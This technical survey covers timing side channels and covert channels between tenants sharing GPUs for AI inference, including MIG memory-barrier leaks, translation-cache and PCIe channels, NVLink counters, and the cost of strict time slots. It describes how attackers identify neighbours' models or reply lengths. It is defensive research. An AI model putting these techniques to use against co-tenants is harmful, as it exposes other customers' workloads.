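Ge and colleagues say that the system would have to divide each connection into time slots or partition its bandwidth in hardware. Suppose four tenants share a memory controller, each with a 50-nanosecond slot in a 200-nanosecond cycle. If Ben's request arrives just after his slot has begun, it waits almost 200 nanoseconds, even if the other three tenants are idle, because the wait depends only on when the request arrives. The controller must also leave the memory chips in the same state after every slot. Otherwise, Ana's last request could speed up or delay Ben's next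 one, because the chips keep recently used rows of data ready for quick access.

The drawback is that Ben never gets more than a quarter of the bandwidth, so a model that spends most of its time fetching weights could take nearly four times as long per token as it would with the full bandwidth.

Intel has a feature that limits how much memory bandwidth each core uses, but Ge and colleagues say the limits are too approximate to stop covert channels. In 2019, Heiser and colleagues wrote that no mainstream processor had the necessary hardware. They worried little about side channels through these connections, since competition for bandwidth shows how much data a victim moves but not which addresses it uses. That is more reassuring for encryption keys than for AI workloads, because Kim and colleagues could identify a neighbour's model from the lengths of its turns alone. A record of bandwidth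 use might be just as distinctive.

### Fixed-rate commands to a cloud GPU

Fixed slots can also hide some of a tenant's work from the cloud operator. Even if a tenant encrypts all data on its way to the GPU, the operator can still see, through the host computer, when commands arrive and when results leave. Telekine, a 2020 paper, showed that the timing of an image-recognition model's layers can reveal which of two classes an encrypted picture belongs to with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With more classes, the accuracy was lower but still better than chance.

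Telekine moves the tenant's program to the tenant's own computer, which sends encrypted commands to the GPU on a fixed timetable. For example, the computer might start 16 kernels every 3 milliseconds and transfer 4 megabytes in each direction every 6 milliseconds. Telekine keeps all commands of one type the same size by splitting large transfers and padding small ones. If the program has nothing to send, Telekine sends a dummy command, as an E1 line sends bits that stand for silence.

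The overhead depends on how much computation each exchange involves:

| Task | Slowdown with Telekine |
|---|---|
| Training three image-recognition models | 10% to 22% |
| Recognising 64 images at once, between Austin and Dallas | 0% to 8% |
| Same, on a simulated long-distance connection | 52% to 67% |
| Recognising one image, between Austin and Dallas | 6.6 to 10 times as long |

For one of the models, a single image took 200 milliseconds instead of 20. Large batches keep the GPU busy while the next commands wait for their slots, but a single image leaves little work to fill the wait. A chatbot serving one user would probably slow down in a similar way, since it produces its reply in many small steps.

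Telekine doesn't hide everything from the operator. It uses different timetables for different kinds of work, so the operator can tell image recognition from the analysis of road networks. The operator can also see the total running time unless the tenant chooses to disguise it. Most importantly, Telekine needs a GPU that keeps its memory secret from the operator and has no side channels between tenants. Telekine protects commands only on their way to the GPU, so the GPU itself must meet the requirements in the previous table.

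### A server that follows a simulated timetable

None of these methods separates customers whose requests share a batch on an inference server. The operating system treats that server as a single program, so only the server itself can hide one customer's cached text from another.

Sun and Xiao designed a way to do this. A simulation of the server runs alongside the real one and receives the same requests, but never lets one customer benefit from another's cached text. The real server uses the shared cache to skip work, but releases everything when the simulated server would have released it.

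Suppose a step takes 156 milliseconds on the simulated server, but the real server finishes in 88 because Ana's text is in the cache. The real server then waits 68 milliseconds before sending any tokens or starting the next step. Ben's reply and all the replies after it arrive as if the text had not been cached. Without the wait, the later replies would reveal the saving too. Bills and error messages must also match the simulation.

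Sun and Xiao proved that this hides cached text completely under certain premises:

- Every real step finishes within the time allowed for the simulated one, which the provider sets in advance from the number and length of the requests.
- The server releases results at exactly the right moment.
- A reply depends only on the customer's own request, which requires batch-invariant kernels.
- The length of the victim's replies and the timing of later requests don't depend on what the text says.

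The proof covers one server, and doesn't extend to mixture-of-experts models.

The first two premises are hard to meet on a real GPU. Sun and Xiao tested them with a small program that ran only the matrix multiplications of an 8-billion-parameter model. They took the usual duration of each step, added a safety margin, and measured how well an attacker could still detect a cache hit:

| Margin | Attacker's advantage |
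|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.55 |
| 5% | No detectable leak |

The leak came from the GPU's speed. After a hit, the GPU sits idle until the simulated step ends, and then runs the next steps faster. Those steps miss their deadlines less often than they would without the hit, and the attacker notices the difference. With a 5% margin, no difference was detectable, and steps took 2.3% longer than they would have without pauses.

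A repeat of the test was less encouraging. No step missed its deadline, but the attacker still had an advantage of between 0.19 and 0.57 at nominal margins of 3%, 5% and 7%. Only the 4% margin showed no leak. The calibration had changed, so 4% in the repeat was closest to 5% in the first test. Sun and Xiao traced the remaining leak to the timer that released the results, which fired slightly late by an amount that depended on how long the GPU had been idle. The difference averaged about 10 microseconds, less than a ten-thousandth of a full step. A larger margin can't fix this, since it only sets the timer for a later time.

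### Why the padding keeps costing time

Even with a perfect timer, the provider doesn't know exactly how long skipped work would have taken. Suppose a step takes between 156 and 157 milliseconds. If a cache hit lets the server skip some of the work, the provider has to hold the results until 157 milliseconds, because 156 might be too early. It also has to wait until 157 when there is no hit, or Ben could tell the two cases apart.

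Sun and Xiao proved this as a theorem for a server that always has enough prompts to fill its steps. To hide hits completely, the provider must add its full uncertainty about a step's duration to every step that might contain a hit. The theorem has exceptions for kinds of step that have run before, and for servers that replace skipped work with other work of the same shape.

The waiting time therefore grows for as long as the server is busy, while each hit saves time only once. If every step might contain a hit and the uncertainty is a fraction u of a step, the padding uses up a saving of s seconds after about

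s / u

seconds. A hit on 1,024 tokens saves 0.068 seconds. If the provider can predict durations to within 0.13%, the padding has used up that saving after about 50 seconds. With an uncertainty of 16%, it takes 0.4 seconds. For 4,096 tokens, the range is from about 2 to 230 seconds. More frequent hits spread the cost, but customers still get no faster replies. The provider gains only idle GPU time, which might save energy. To avoid the speed differences seen in the test, it would also have to lock the GPU's clock.

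An older approach, predictive mitigation, tries to avoid constant worst-case padding by releasing results on a predicted schedule, which the server slows after each wrong prediction. Sun and Xiao applied it to recordings from an otherwise idle server. At a setting that guaranteed an advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, replies after a cache hit arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later than they would have with a separate salt for each customer, so customers would have been better off without the shared cache.

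The simulated timetable hides what Ana wrote, but not that she wrote something. The simulated server receives her requests when she sends them, so a long prompt from her still delays Ben's next tokens. To hide her activity as well, the simulation would have to reserve time for her prompts even when she sent none.

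## Do hardware partitions and separate machines leak less?

Instead of taking turns on a whole GPU, Ana and Ben could each have part of it all the time. Suppose a job takes 10 milliseconds on the whole chip. Ideally, it would take Ben about 20 milliseconds whether he has the whole chip half of the time, as with equal fixed slots, or half of the chip all the time, as with a partition. In both cases, whatever Ana doesn't use of her share stays idle.

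A partition has no changeovers, though. Ben's caches hold only his own data, so the GPU doesn't have to empty them every few milliseconds, and Ana has no turns that could overrun into his. Whether data leaks depends instead on how separate the two parts really are. Telephone companies could also give each call its own pair of wires, but pairs in the same cable still picked up faint signals from each other.

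### What Multi-Instance GPU divides

NVIDIA introduced Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) in 2020 with the A100, a data-centre GPU. MIG divides one GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own processors and L1 caches. According to NVIDIA's MIG guide, each instance also has its own path through the entire memory system, including its own share of the L2 cache and its own memory controllers.

This should remove the L2 footprint, which time-sliced tenants have no good way to erase. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed that it mostly does. On an H100, the A100's successor, no reading or writing in one instance displaced data from another's share of the cache. The one exception they found is that when a program ends in any instance, the GPU empties the L2 cache of all of them. A neighbour could notice this, but programs end too rarely for it to reveal much.

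The instances are still parts of one chip on one circuit board, so they share a power supply, a connection to the host computer and some control hardware. Researchers have found leaks through several shared parts, but many of their results are for covert channels rather than side channels.

### A translation cache that all instances shared

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) examined translation caches, the kind of hardware that Jin and colleagues later used to spy between virtual machines. The GPUs in the study have three levels of these caches. The first two belong to groups of processors, and MIG gives each group to a single instance. But all instances on the A100 and the smaller A30 shared the third level.

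The researchers tested a covert channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. They used several of their own accounts to get three instances on one A100. A program in one instance sent data to a program in another at 31 kilobits a second, with about 0.2% of the bits wrong. Training an image-recognition model in the third instance made no difference. When the sender's instance was also training a model, the sender and the training program had to take turns, and the rate fell to 25 kilobits a second.

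At 31 kilobits a second, a hidden program could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8 milliseconds. Sending the weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each would take about 47 days.

An ordinary victim reveals much less through this cache because it seldom uses it. The second-level cache has 2,048 entries, each with room for the translations of 16 pages of 2 megabytes, so it covers

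2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB.

No instance on these GPUs had more than 40 gigabytes of memory, so once a program has started up, it finds nearly all its address translations without using the shared third level.

In a preliminary side-channel test on an A30, a classifier identified which of six machine-learning frameworks, the software used to build and run models, was starting up in another instance. It was right every time, even when the victim trained a different model or used different data. This leaks the workload's identity, but the leak is mild because many customers use the same few frameworks.

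Zhang, Allen and colleagues also built a defence for existing GPUs. A guard program in a spare instance monitors the shared cache and fills it with noise when it detects unusual use. This disrupted the covert channel without slowing a neighbour's training, but the company can't rent out the guard's instance. The lasting solution is to divide the cache in hardware. According to Gu, Levine and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has closed this side channel on the generation that includes the H100.

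### The connection to the host computer

MIG doesn't divide PCIe, the connection that carries data between the GPU and the host computer. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues split an A100 into seven instances and timed transfers into one of them. The transfer time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances transferring data. This is statistical multiplexing again, since each instance gets whatever bandwidth the others leave.

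Cooperating programs in two instances could communicate at 6.8 kilobits a second with an error rate of 3.3%. In a side-channel attack, a classifier used PCIe traffic to identify which of 12 language models the victim was running. It was right 94% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

The victim in this test kept part of the model's weights in the host's memory and fetched them as needed, which people do when a model is too large for the GPU. A model that fits in its instance makes little use of PCIe after loading. The attack therefore threatens tenants who try to save money by running a large model in a small instance.

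Giving each instance a fixed share of PCIe would stop the interference. Miao and colleagues expect this would probably slow transfers, for the same reason that empty slots do.

### Clock speeds and video engines

Two programs can communicate through a shared clock even if they share no cache or memory. An RTX 3080's main memory runs at 405 megahertz when the GPU is idle and 9,251 megahertz when any program runs a kernel, even an empty one. Ordinary users can read the current speed from the driver, so one program can signal to another by keeping the memory fast for longer or shorter periods.

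Miao and colleagues sent only half a bit per second this way, so a 256-bit key would take more than eight minutes. They argue that dividing the GPU in time or in space can't close the channel. This is plausible for any GPU with one memory clock for all tenants, but they tested it only with MPS, which has no hardware partitions, so they didn't show that it works between MIG instances. They also didn't build a side channel from it. A neighbour who only watched the clock would learn that somebody was using the GPU, but probably not what for.

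Under MPS, an attacker could also tell which of 40 websites a user was visiting from how busy the GPU's video decoder was. The sites all played videos automatically, and the classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. All programs share the video engines under MPS, whereas MIG divides them among instances, so a hardware partition should be a real improvement for this leak.

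### Memory barriers on newer GPUs

The most revealing leak between MIG instances comes from memory barriers. A barrier is a command that makes a program's earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. Gu, Levine and colleagues found that on the H100, a barrier in one instance also affects the L2 cache in the others. Certain reads from that cache take longer, by 0.7% on average when the neighbour is constantly starting kernels.

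That is enough for Ben to follow Ana's work, because on this generation of GPUs the driver issues barriers every time a program starts a kernel. A language model starts kernels in quick succession during decode, but less often during prefill, when each one runs for longer. Ben can therefore see when Ana's model begins its reply and when it stops.

The researchers recorded 20 language models, each with many different prompts, and trained a classifier that told them apart with an F1 score of 94.3%. Kim and colleagues got almost the same score, 94.4%, for 20 image-recognition models on time-sliced GPUs. The models and GPUs were different, so the risks aren't necessarily equal, but the partition didn't prevent identification.

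In another test, the victim ran a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, whose replies were between 30 and 100 tokens long. The researchers used the duration of decode to infer the exact length of the reply and were right 97.4% of the time. They could also estimate the length of the prompt, but this was very difficult with Llama-3.2 1B because prefill was so short. The two lengths together give some idea of the task, since summarizing usually involves a long prompt and a short reply, but they don't reveal the text.

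Between cooperating programs, this channel carried at most 1.57 kilobits per second, about a twentieth of the rate through the shared third-level translation cache. But it reveals far more about an ordinary victim, because a language model starts kernels throughout its work and uses that cache mainly at the beginning. A covert channel's speed is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a tenant.

These accuracy figures assume favourable conditions:

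- Attacker and victim were alone on the GPU. With two other instances each starting 3,000 kernels a second, the covert channel's capacity fell by half, and the side channels would presumably suffer too.
- The model handled one request at a time. With larger batches, an attacker might see several replies end but couldn't tell which belonged to which prompt.
- The classifier chose from a fixed list, as in the time-slicing experiments.

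Gu, Levine and colleagues argue that MIG instances often receive requests one at a time, because people use them for light work. This pattern seems likely for a personal assistant, but less likely for a company that serves many customers from one instance.

The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also crossed between instances, but starting a kernel didn't trigger them, so the covert channel worked there but the side channels didn't. The newer generation closed the leak through the translation cache but had a more informative leak elsewhere.

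A tenant could hide the pattern by paying for a second instance and issuing barriers at random from it. The tenant could also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, but this requires a lot of programming, and much of the code is in NVIDIA's closed libraries.

### A whole GPU for each tenant

Suppose Ana and Ben now each rent a GPU. Large AI servers often have eight GPUs connected by NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe. If both tenants' programs run under one operating system, Ben's program may be able to use memory on Ana's GPU.

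*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) showed why this is dangerous. When Ben's program reads data from the memory of Ana's GPU, the data go into the L2 cache of her GPU, not his. He can then measure how her program uses that cache without running anything on her GPU. On a server with eight P100 GPUs, two cooperating programs exchanged about 4 megabytes a second, a thousand times the rate through the translation cache under MIG. In side-channel tests, the researchers identified the application on the other GPU and worked out how many neurons one layer of a small network had.

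MIG wouldn't have helped, because it separates tenants only within a GPU. Separate virtual machines should help, as long as neither can access the memory of the other's GPU.

Even if tenants can't touch each other's memory, they may still share the links. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, measured how much a neighbour's NVLink traffic delayed their own transfers. They also read counters that record how much data crosses each link, including other users' data. They tried to recognise 18 applications, ten of which were training neural networks and the rest simulating molecules. The table gives the best F1 score for each set-up:

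| GPUs used by the victim | P100 server, delays only | P100 server, delays and counters | V100 cloud server, delays only | V100 cloud server, delays and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 95% | 89% | 89% |
| 8 | 82% | 91% | 73% | 85% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Blocking the counters therefore helps a little, but the delays alone are usually enough.

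In another test, the victim used the graphics program Blender to draw one of 50 cartoon characters. The researchers identified the character with an F1 score of 87% from delays alone and 92% with the counters. Identifying a character comes closer to revealing the victim's content than identifying an application does, but the attacker again needs a list of candidates.

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues also report a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud, with an F1 score of 89% for the same 50 characters. The attacker's and victim's machines each had two GPUs and sent nothing to each other, but the attacker's counters changed with the victim's traffic. The attack depended on these counters, which a tenant may be able to unlock with an older driver, as in *Leaky DNN*.

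However, the researchers rented a single Google machine with four GPUs and created both virtual machines inside it themselves. The test shows that the hardware can leak information between virtual machines, but not that Google places two customers on linked GPUs. It also used V100 GPUs, which have second-generation NVLink. The researchers left for future work newer servers in which the GPUs communicate through a central switch.

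A tenant who rents the entire server avoids these leaks, because nobody else uses its links.

### What confidential computing adds

Partitions protect tenants from one another, while confidential computing is mainly meant to protect them from the operator. It runs a customer's virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose contents the operator's software can't read. NVIDIA brought this to GPUs with the H100. Data is encrypted when it crosses PCIe, and the GPU stops the host from reading its memory.

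Encryption doesn't hide when data is sent or how much is sent, so an operator who watches the traffic may still learn about a tenant's work, as the Telekine study showed.

NVIDIA claims some protection against timing attacks by other tenants. Its white paper on confidential computing lists cache attacks as mitigated, according to Gu, Levine and colleagues. The GPU also switches off its performance profiler in confidential computing mode, which removes one source of measurements. But the claim about caches doesn't cover delays on PCIe, and the attack through memory barriers needs only an ordinary clock.

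It is unknown whether that attack works with confidential computing switched on. NVIDIA released drivers for confidential computing on single GPUs in February 2024 and on groups of GPUs a year later. Gu, Levine and colleagues tested MIG without confidential computing because NVIDIA had no drivers that combined the two when they wrote their paper. On its product page, NVIDIA presents the combination as a way to isolate tenants on H100-generation GPUs and on the next generation, Blackwell.

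### What the vendors advise

NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues that it recommends MIG and confidential computing, rather than time slices, for tenants who don't trust each other. NVIDIA also tells cloud companies in its guide that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients" and provides "enhanced isolation".

That is mainly a performance guarantee, which is weaker than noninterference. If some of Ben's reads take 0.7% longer because Ana is busy, his work hardly suffers, but he can still learn from the delays which model she is running.

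Gu, Levine and colleagues reported the barrier leak to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA replied that Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation between instances, which makes the signal harder to detect, but gave no details of a remedy for the H100 and H200. Until there is one, a company with those GPUs can avoid this particular leak by giving each tenant a whole GPU.

AMD's MI300X GPU has a similar partitioning feature. The researchers had no AMD GPU to test, but AMD investigated the attack and told them it planned to advise customers to follow established best practices against side channels. For encryption software, those practices usually include making the running time independent of the key. That is harder for a language model, because the server would have to pad every reply to the same length.

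## What would strict slots cost an inference service?

A simulated timetable can hide cached text while customers still share batches. Strict slots would also keep Ana's requests out of Ben's batches, so the provider would lose most of what batching saves. The model's size and the GPU's memory speed are enough for a first estimate of the loss.

### An estimate for 32 customers

As an example, a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB. Llama 3.1 8B is this size, according to *Performance of Llama 3.1 8B AI Inference using vLLM on ND-H100-v5* (Garvey, 2025). The example model runs on an H100, for which NVIDIA lists 80 GB of main memory and a read speed of 3.35 terabytes a second.

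In each decode step, the GPU has to read all the weights from main memory, which takes

16 GB / 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.0048 s, or 4.8 milliseconds.

The calculations themselves take much less time, so the GPU can use the weights for 32 requests while it reads them once. Suppose 32 customers have one request each:

- In one shared batch, each customer gets a token about every 4.8 milliseconds. The GPU produces about 6,700 tokens a second.
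- In exclusive slots of one step, each customer gets a token every 32 × 4.8, or about 153 milliseconds. The GPU produces about 209 tokens a second.

Output falls 32-fold even though the GPU is busy in every slot, because it needs 32 reads of the same 16 GB to do what a shared batch does in one. In the queueing model, by contrast, TDMA lost time only when a slot's owner had nothing to run.

Slots would be fast enough for a few customers. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (Salaria, Liu and Gonzalez, 2025) uses 50 milliseconds per token as the limit for live chat, and ten customers in one-step slots would just meet it. But together they would have to pay for a whole H100 that produces only 209 tokens a second in total.

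### How close is the estimate?

The 4.8 milliseconds are a lower limit. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured 16.1 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with ordinary PyTorch software. Much of the extra time was probably spent launching kernels from the host computer, which accounted for a large part of the delay in Chen's tests of a similar model.

Better software comes close to the limit. NVIDIA's *Performance* reports 4.63 milliseconds per token for one request to the same model and 5.19 with 25 requests at once. The first figure is slightly below the estimate, so the test must have used either faster memory or fewer bytes per parameter. NVIDIA lists four GPUs but does not say which one it used. With 25 requests, each customer waited 12% longer per token, but total output rose 22-fold.

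Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran another 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. It generated 140 tokens a second with one request at a time and 3,377 with batches of 32, so a batch 32 times larger gave 24 times the throughput. At $4 an hour for the GPU, the cost of a million tokens fell from $7.96 to $0.33.

### KV caches, computation and prompts

Part of the gap comes from the KV caches, which the estimate leaves out. Each request has its own, so a batch doesn't save any of this reading. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and for every token each layer stores 8 sets of keys and 8 of values, with 128 numbers of two bytes in each set:

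2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

A conversation of 2,048 tokens therefore takes up 0.27 GB, and 32 of them 8.6 GB. A batched step now takes 7.3 milliseconds instead of 4.8, and a full round of 32 slots takes 155 milliseconds instead of 153, so the loss shrinks from 32-fold to 21-fold.

Computation sets another limit. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 16 billion operations for the whole model. An H100 can do about 990 trillion of these a second. (NVIDIA advertises twice that, but the higher figure applies only when half the weights are zero.) One token therefore takes 0.016 milliseconds of computation, and 32 tokens take half a millisecond, which the GPU can do while it reads the weights. At about 295 tokens per batch, computation takes as long as reading, and larger batches add little throughput. The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?*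 arrives at the same threshold.

In practice, the gain flattens sooner. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that a smaller model's running time hardly changed up to about 32 requests and then grew. With 256 requests, output was 34 times as high as with one request.

In prefill, a prompt of 300 tokens or more can keep the processors busy by itself, so it loses little when an exclusive slot prevents it from sharing a batch. A service with long prompts and short replies would therefore lose less than estimated.

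### Tenants with their own batches

The 32-fold loss assumes one request per slot. If Ana's company has 25 employees using the model at once, their requests can share a batch in her slot, and the GPU reads the weights once for all 25.

NVIDIA's measurements make it possible to estimate the effect. Suppose a server has 100 requests in progress, divided equally among its tenants. Slots last one step, and switching takes no time:

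| Tenants | Requests per tenant | Total output, tokens per second | Loss compared with one shared batch | Time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 215 | 57-fold | 463 ms |
| 20 | 5 | 1,077 | 11-fold | 92 ms |
| 4 | 25 | 4,679 | 2.6-fold | 21 ms |
| 2 | 50 | 8,018 | 1.5-fold | 12 ms |
| All in one shared batch | – | 12,215 | – | 8 ms |

The loss becomes small when two tenants have 100 requests each. A shared batch of 200 produced 13,348 tokens a second, only 9% more than a batch of 100, because one tenant's 100 requests nearly saturate the GPU on their own.

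Memory makes such large batches harder to reach, because requests waiting for their next slot still need their KV caches. Verma found that an H100 running a 14-billion-parameter model had room for 245,088 cached tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768. If eight tenants divide this space equally, each has room for 14 of the shorter requests but not even one of the longer ones. The provider also can't lend Ben the space Ana isn't using, because he could tell how busy she is from how much he gets.

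### How long should a slot be?

So far, switching has taken no time. Let T be the length of a slot, p the padded time for the reset after it, and N the number of tenants. Tenants can use a share

T / (T + p)

of the GPU's time. Once a tenant's slot and reset are over, the wait for the next turn is

(N − 1)(T + p).

Khodabandehlou and colleagues measured about 0.2 milliseconds for an ordinary switch on a data-centre GPU, and *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) gives about 0.1. Neither switch clears everything that a leak-free slot would have to clear, so p = 0.2 milliseconds is optimistic. For eight tenants with one request each, it gives:

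| Slot length T | Usable share | Longest wait for a turn | Average time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 90.9% | 15.4 ms | 42 ms |
| 20 ms | 99.0% | 141 ms | 40 ms |
| 200 ms | 99.9% | 1.4 s | 39 ms |

The last column uses the 4.8-millisecond step. A 2-millisecond slot is too short for one step, so the GPU has to stop partway through and continue in the tenant's next turn. A 20-millisecond slot fits four complete steps, and a 200-millisecond slot fits 41.

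Slot length hardly affects the average speed, but it does affect how evenly the tokens arrive. With 200-millisecond slots, Ben gets 41 tokens in quick succession and then nothing for 1.4 seconds. A chat program could show the words at an even pace, but they would start appearing later.

If the reset took 2 milliseconds instead of 0.2, the usable share would be 50% with the shortest slots and 91% with 20-millisecond ones. A slow reset is therefore practical if tenants can accept longer waits.

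Strict slots delay long prompts by more than the average. In the earlier example with three customers, Ana's 3,000-token prompt took about 200 milliseconds of GPU time. With eight tenants and 20-millisecond slots, the same prompt needs ten turns, and the last one ends about 1.5 seconds after the first began.

Agents are programs in which a model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results, so they have to wait for a turn many times. In *Talaria*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded 445 such programs working on software problems. The median task took 11 model calls, and the median gap between calls was 0.39 seconds. With 200-millisecond slots and eight tenants, waiting for turns could add as much as 15 seconds to an 11-call task.

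### When every tenant has a different model

Tenants who use the same model can share one copy of its weights, but each additional model needs its own weights in memory. Four 16 GB models on an 80 GB H100 leave 16 GB for everything else, including the KV caches. A fifth would fill the memory.

The alternative is to load the next model at every switch. NVIDIA gives 128 GB a second for the H100's PCIe connection to the host computer, but this counts both directions, so loading 16 GB takes at least a quarter of a second. If loading may take no more than a tenth of the time, each slot has to last 2.25 seconds. With eight tenants, each then waits 17.5 seconds for a turn.

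Switching can take much longer in real systems. *JointServe* (2026) reports 68 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model when the server restarts and reads the weights from disk. Meng and colleagues kept the weights in the host computer's memory and had three models of more than 100 billion parameters take turns on eight GPUs. The median switch took 1.5 seconds. They warn that if switching takes up much of each round, sharing becomes "a throughput tax". Their system lets only rarely used models take turns and gives each popular model its own GPUs.

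### A small GPU or a share of a large one?

A tenant who needs only an eighth of an H100 could rent a smaller GPU instead. Chen gives one cloud company's list prices in May 2026 as $3.50 an hour for an H100 and $0.30 an hour for an L4, a small data-centre GPU. An eighth of the H100 would cost about $0.44 an hour.

For a single request to Llama 3.1 8B, memory speed limits an L4 to one token every 54 milliseconds and an eighth of an H100 to one every 39 milliseconds. The H100 share costs more, so the cost per token is almost equal. With the ordinary software Chen tested, the L4 took 70 milliseconds per token and an eighth of the H100 would have taken 129, so the L4 would have been both faster and cheaper.

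With the L4, the tenant also avoids the resets, the waits and any neighbour on the same chip. But the L4 has only 24 GB of memory, and in Chen's tests it couldn't run even four requests at once with a model of similar size. A tenant with larger batches needs a larger GPU, at least for part of the day.

That tenant could rent a whole H100 for three hours a day, which costs the same as an eighth of one all day. This is also time-sharing, but the slots are so long that the reset hardly matters. Even the 68-second reload in *JointServe* takes less than 1% of three hours. The provider has time to clear the memory thoroughly and restart the GPU, and the tenant has no neighbour whose turns it could time every few milliseconds. For overnight work, this is simpler than millisecond slots and almost certainly leaks less.

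A provider with several GPUs has even less reason to use short slots. Suppose eight tenants share a server with eight H100s. They could take turns using all eight GPUs, with the model split across the GPUs, or each tenant could have one GPU all the time. Garvey compared these two ways of running Llama 3.1 8B, though without separate tenants. Running a complete copy on each GPU produced 1.9 to 5.2 times as much total output as splitting the model, depending on the task.

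This option isn't available when a model is too large for one GPU. If the model needs all eight GPUs in a server, a tenant who wants dedicated hardware has to rent the whole server. Slots could then make sense for a few companies that use the same large model but don't each have enough work to keep the server busy.

### Which workloads could use slots?

Slots work best when there are few tenants, demand is steady, each tenant has large batches and the work isn't urgent. Document processing can meet the last two conditions. Salaria and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s could serve up to 192 chats within their limit of 50 milliseconds per token. For jobs without such a limit, they suggest batches of up to 512.

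| Workload | Strict slots | Dedicated hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Many tenants with occasional chats | Lose most of the output | A small GPU for each, if the model fits |
| Agents that call tools | Wait for a turn after every call | Better, because each call can start at once |
| One tenant with enough work for a whole GPU | No saving | Better |
| Large jobs once a day | Work, but add needless switching | A whole GPU for a few hours |
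| A few tenants with steady, large batches for the same model | Small loss | Better if each can fill a GPU; otherwise partly idle |

Steady demand matters because strict slots prevent the provider from filling one tenant's idle time with another tenant's work. When Khodabandehlou and colleagues ran training jobs in the idle moments of GPUs, the services on those GPUs still met their deadlines 95.8% of the time, compared with 97.9% when they ran alone.

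Suppose Ana's and Ben's companies each process 100 documents at a time, in alternating 200-millisecond slots. Together they get about 9% less done than they would in a shared batch. If Ana's company runs out of documents at noon, Ben's still gets only half of the GPU's time. The GPU sits idle for the other half, so each token costs twice as much as it did in the morning.
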